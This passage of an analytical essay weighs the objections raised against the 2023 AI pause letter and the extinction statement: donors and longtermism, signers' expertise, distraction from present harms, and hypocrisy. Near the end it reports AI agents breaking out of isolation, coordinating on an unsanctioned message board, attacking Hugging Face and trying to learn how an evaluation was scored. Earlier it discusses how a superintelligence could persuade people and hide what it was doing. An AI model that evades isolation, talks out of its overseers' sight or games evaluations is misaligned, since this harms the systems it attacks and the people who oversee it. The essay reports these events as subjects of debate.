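Critics worried about the donors' philosophy at least as much as about their money. Many effective altruists had concluded that reducing existential risk was one of the best uses of money or time. Longtermism is one way to reach this conclusion, because the distant future could contain a vast number of people.

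A critic writing for Fast Company Middle East gave the example of a one-in-a-million chance that aliens will land and kill everyone. As in Patrick Lin's calculation for Principle 21, the danger looks small if one counts only people alive today but enormous if one adds the trillions who would never be born. The critic doubted that anyone should rank such a remote danger with nuclear war, which is much more probable.

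Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized the pause letter in a joint statement on 31 March 2023. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called the Future of Life Institute "a longtermist organization" whose vision included people who "colonize space, and create trillions of digital people". They weren't surprised that the institute had written the letter, but were dismayed at how many computing professionals supported it.

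The institute denies any affiliation with longtermism or effective altruism. Critics can point to its funding, including money from Open Philanthropy, and to its co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, given money to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and backed OpenAI early on. The Center for AI Safety's links to these movements are at least as close. Open Philanthropy made one of its large grants to the center in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, 2023).

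A signer did not have to be a longtermist. Even a small chance of extinction means millions of expected deaths among people already alive, so someone who cares only about them has reason enough to worry. The longtermist argument matters mainly when the probability is tiny.

Musk's gift probably does not explain why most of the professors signed. Professors signed the 2015 letter before the gift, and not all recipients of the grants that followed supported the later warnings. Dietterich and Francesca Rossi both received grants, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Rossi sat on its scientific advisory board with Stuart Russell, as Siegel reported. Neither Dietterich nor Rossi was on the extinction statement's list in October 2024, though Russell, Moshe Vardi and Jacob Steinhardt also received grants and did sign. Even if each of the 37 funded teams had included five professors and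 all of them had signed the pause letter, they would have made up only about 12 per cent of the 1,500 professors who did.

More worryingly, donors may have changed who became a professor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that the spending had created a pipeline of talent into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The University of Oxford expected its share of the 2015 grants to make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

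If donors pay for 50 new academic posts and fill them with people who are already worried about AI risk, the next open letter can have 50 more academic signatures without anyone having changed their mind or been bribed. This is a good reason to give less weight to signers whose careers grew out of such funding. It hardly applies to Hinton, Bengio or Barto, who were eminent long before this funding began.

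### Did the signers know enough?

Critics complained that physicists and philosophers were warning about a technology they hadn't studied, and that computer scientists were making predictions about society. The two complaints are about different parts of the same argument. For AI to cause extinction, roughly three things have to happen:

- People build systems that are capable enough to do it.
- Those systems pursue harmful goals, or someone uses them to do harm.
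- Everyone else fails to stop it.

A machine-learning researcher knows most about the first two, while the third depends on governments, companies and armies. Suppose a computer scientist puts the first at 50 per cent and the second, given the first, at 30 per cent, for a combined chance of 15 per cent. The overall risk is then 0.75 per cent if the chance that people fail to stop it is 5 per cent, and 12 per cent if that chance is 80 per cent. An expert on neural networks could therefore be right about the first two and still misjudge the overall risk by a factor of 16.

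Some sceptics focus on this third step. Swoboda and colleagues describe an argument by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated, which would give people many chances to intervene. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could persuade people, make money on financial markets and hide what it was doing. They find the earlier chances to intervene more promising, and they regard the pause letter as an attempt to use one. The two sides disagree about how well institutions would cope with a very clever opponent, and having a Turing Award or a physics degree is of little help in judging that.

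*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema*, doubted that anybody could have the relevant expertise. It argued that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning for the distant future is impractical. If so, neither confident alarm nor confident reassurance is justified. Critics quoted by the *Washington Post* went further and thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

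Philosophers do have something to contribute, because what to do about an uncertain danger is partly a philosophical question. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who signed the pause letter, addressed it in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Judging that principle doesn't require knowing how to train a neural network, but applying it requires an estimate of the probability, for which Price had to rely on others.

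The objection that signatories lacked expertise in AI applies more to professors than to executives, and it is a good reason to ignore many of the professors' signatures. The Center for AI Safety classed fewer than half of the professors on the extinction statement's original list as AI scientists. Among the rest, a political scientist or a specialist in nuclear war might still have useful knowledge about whether people would stop a disaster in time.

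The objection becomes unreasonable if critics apply both halves of it to everyone, because computer scientists could then not discuss society, other people could not discuss AI, and nobody could discuss the effect of AI on society. The sensible remedy is collaboration, which the critics themselves practised. The reply by Lazar and colleagues had three authors: a philosopher, a computer scientist and the co-founder of a company that teaches machine learning.

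### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

The critics who argued that the warnings were a distraction included researchers whose work the pause letter cited. The letter's first sentence is a claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work in the Future of Life Institute's footnote to that sentence is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (listed as "Shmitchell"). The title refers to their view that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training data, without understanding them.

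Gebru objected that the paper's message was nearly the opposite of the letter's. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, she wrote that one of the paper's main points was that claiming language models have human-competitive intelligence is among their biggest harms. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted in a way that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

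Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, had a different objection. Her research did concern existential risks, but she had argued that present-day AI could already make them worse by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war, without first reaching human-level intelligence. She also thought it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter's planned charges for research data were already hampering her laboratory's work on misinformation.

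Tegmark replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is a fair rule for citations, but it doesn't justify this one. *Stochastic Parrots* agreed with half of the sentence, that AI systems posed serious risks, but rejected the other half, the description of those systems as human-competitive. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cited, had no complaint and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

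In a joint statement, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business, and that it was dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They argued that describing software as a mind makes people believe there is a sentient being behind it. They wanted attention on companies that exploited workers and were rapidly centralising power. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

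#### Kapoor and Narayanan's critique

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the argument in the most detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the signers that misinformation, effects on work and safety were three of AI's main risks, but thought that in each case the letter described a speculative problem and missed a real one.

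| Subject | Danger in the pause letter | Danger that Kapoor and Narayanan thought more real |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Machines flood people with propaganda | People trust mistaken answers. The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles that it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | Machines take every job | Companies use artists' work without paying, and paid workers less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT |
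| Safety | People lose control of civilisation | Attackers trick AI assistants into revealing personal data or shutting down systems |

They doubted there would be a flood of propaganda because the difficult part had always been distributing false stories, not writing them. They also thought the fear of propaganda gave companies an excuse for secrecy, since OpenAI had cited misuse as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises.

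Kapoor and Narayanan also objected to a pause on practical grounds. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly because the weapons are expensive and difficult to build. Language models were far cheaper, the knowledge needed to build them was widespread, and a compressed 4-gigabyte model could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI like other products, with different rules for a search engine and a medical device. This is a strong objection to containing all language models, but the pause letter concerned only models more powerful than GPT-4, which very few companies could train.

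Narayanan acknowledged "valid long-term concerns" in a tweet quoted by Techdirt, but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute likewise thought the letter distracted from the regulation and enforcement that people needed "in the here and now".

The Future of Life Institute answered that current and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive". It acknowledged harms including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI. Tegmark had once used the distraction argument himself. When the institute announced its grants in 2015, as a new *Terminator* film came out, he said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

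#### Testing for distraction

The argument needs evidence that concern about one danger reduces concern about another, since people can take both seriously.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

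The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose slightly. Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause it.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and without it about three or four would pass the usual threshold by luck if no effects existed. In the third and largest experiment, the impact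 rating rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. If the headlines distract people, the effect is too small or unreliable to show up consistently in samples of thousands.

The experiments measured individuals who had just read five headlines, so they can't show what happens when a minister with little time for AI spends it on extinction risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals, but treats distraction's effect on funding, regulation and political agendas as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

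*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasised tangible problems, such as misuse, misinformation and economic harm, more than academic papers on AI risk did. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also doubt that fear of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and suggest that ChatGPT caused both.

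Swoboda and colleagues concede that the warnings could cause some distraction. A regulator who worries about bias might require companies to clean their training data, while one who worries about losing control might think this useless. Money is also limited, but funding research on extinction takes money from research on discrimination only if the donor would otherwise have spent it there. Open Philanthropy might have given its millions to pandemic preparedness instead. Nobody has shown what donors or ministers would have done without the warnings.

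Of the five objections, only the charge that the letters distracted from present harms applies equally to professors and executives, since a headline has the same effect whoever inspired it. Many early signers of the pause letter were themselves worried mostly about present harms, so they weren't trying to draw attention away from them, but they may still have helped to do so.

### Did the signers act as if they believed it?

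Some critics judged the signers by what they did next. Kayser-Bril wrote that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it, and suspected that the moratorium had another purpose. Musk is the best example, since he launched an AI company within months. The claim is too sweeping for the other executives who signed, because hardly any of them could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4, so most had nothing to pause.

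The charge fits the extinction statement better, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and kept building AI. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, compared them to people who shout "hold me back!" and called the statement a form of bluffing, though he told Popular Science by email that most of them "mean well."

Executives usually argue that stopping alone would achieve little, because their rivals would continue and the laboratory that cared enough to stop would lose its influence. This position is coherent, but an executive who held it could have publicly promised to stop if named rivals did too, which would have been binding only if those rivals agreed. Some companies have instead weakened their promises. The organisers of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic cited its decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

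Hypocrisy is also poor evidence about whether AI is dangerous. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer. Her habit might make a patient doubt how strongly she believes it, but the patient shouldn't conclude that cigarettes are safe.

Most of the professors were not training large models that they could stop. The objection that signatories carried on with their own work is weakest against Hinton and Bengio, who changed theirs considerably. It is stronger against professors with posts at AI companies, although some, such as Scott Aaronson and Anca Dragan, went there to work on safety. It could also apply to professors who teach students the companies hire, because a professor who thinks the field might kill everyone needs to explain why they teach a course that prepares people to speed it up.

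### Which objections has time overtaken?

The claim that human-competitive AI was imaginary has held up worst. In 2023 Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell put the phrase in quotation marks and wrote of "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'". Whether AI models have minds is a separate question, but by late 2026 they compete with humans. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. That November, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026).

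Kapoor and Narayanan's narrower claim has held up better. They argued in 2023 that a model's scores on exams designed for people are weak evidence of its usefulness at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. A system that can help solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics can therefore still be a disappointing research assistant.

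Events have also challenged more recent sceptics. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) concluded that none of the phenomena needed for an existential catastrophe had appeared, including AI that improves itself and AI that strategically works against people's intentions, though it allowed that progress might accelerate. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored. The attack was far from an extinction event, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that such behaviour exists only in theory. AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, though people still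 direct it.

Some critics have moved to positions that don't depend on AI being weak. By April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were describing AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). They expected it to have a large impact but rejected treating it as "a separate species". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects to how a few companies are pursuing AI, not to progress itself. Both views are mainly about what people will do with capable systems and whether they can control them, so a new mathematical proof doesn't refute either.

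Advances in AI do little to strengthen or weaken the objections about interest, sponsorship and conduct, since companies can exaggerate a powerful product as easily as a weak one. They make expertise in politics and law more important, because it is now partly clear whether people can build such systems. They also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan warned that AI assistants might take harmful actions on other people's computers, and they classed this as a near-term security risk, separate from the speculative fear of losing control. The attack on Hugging Face was both a security problem and a loss of control.
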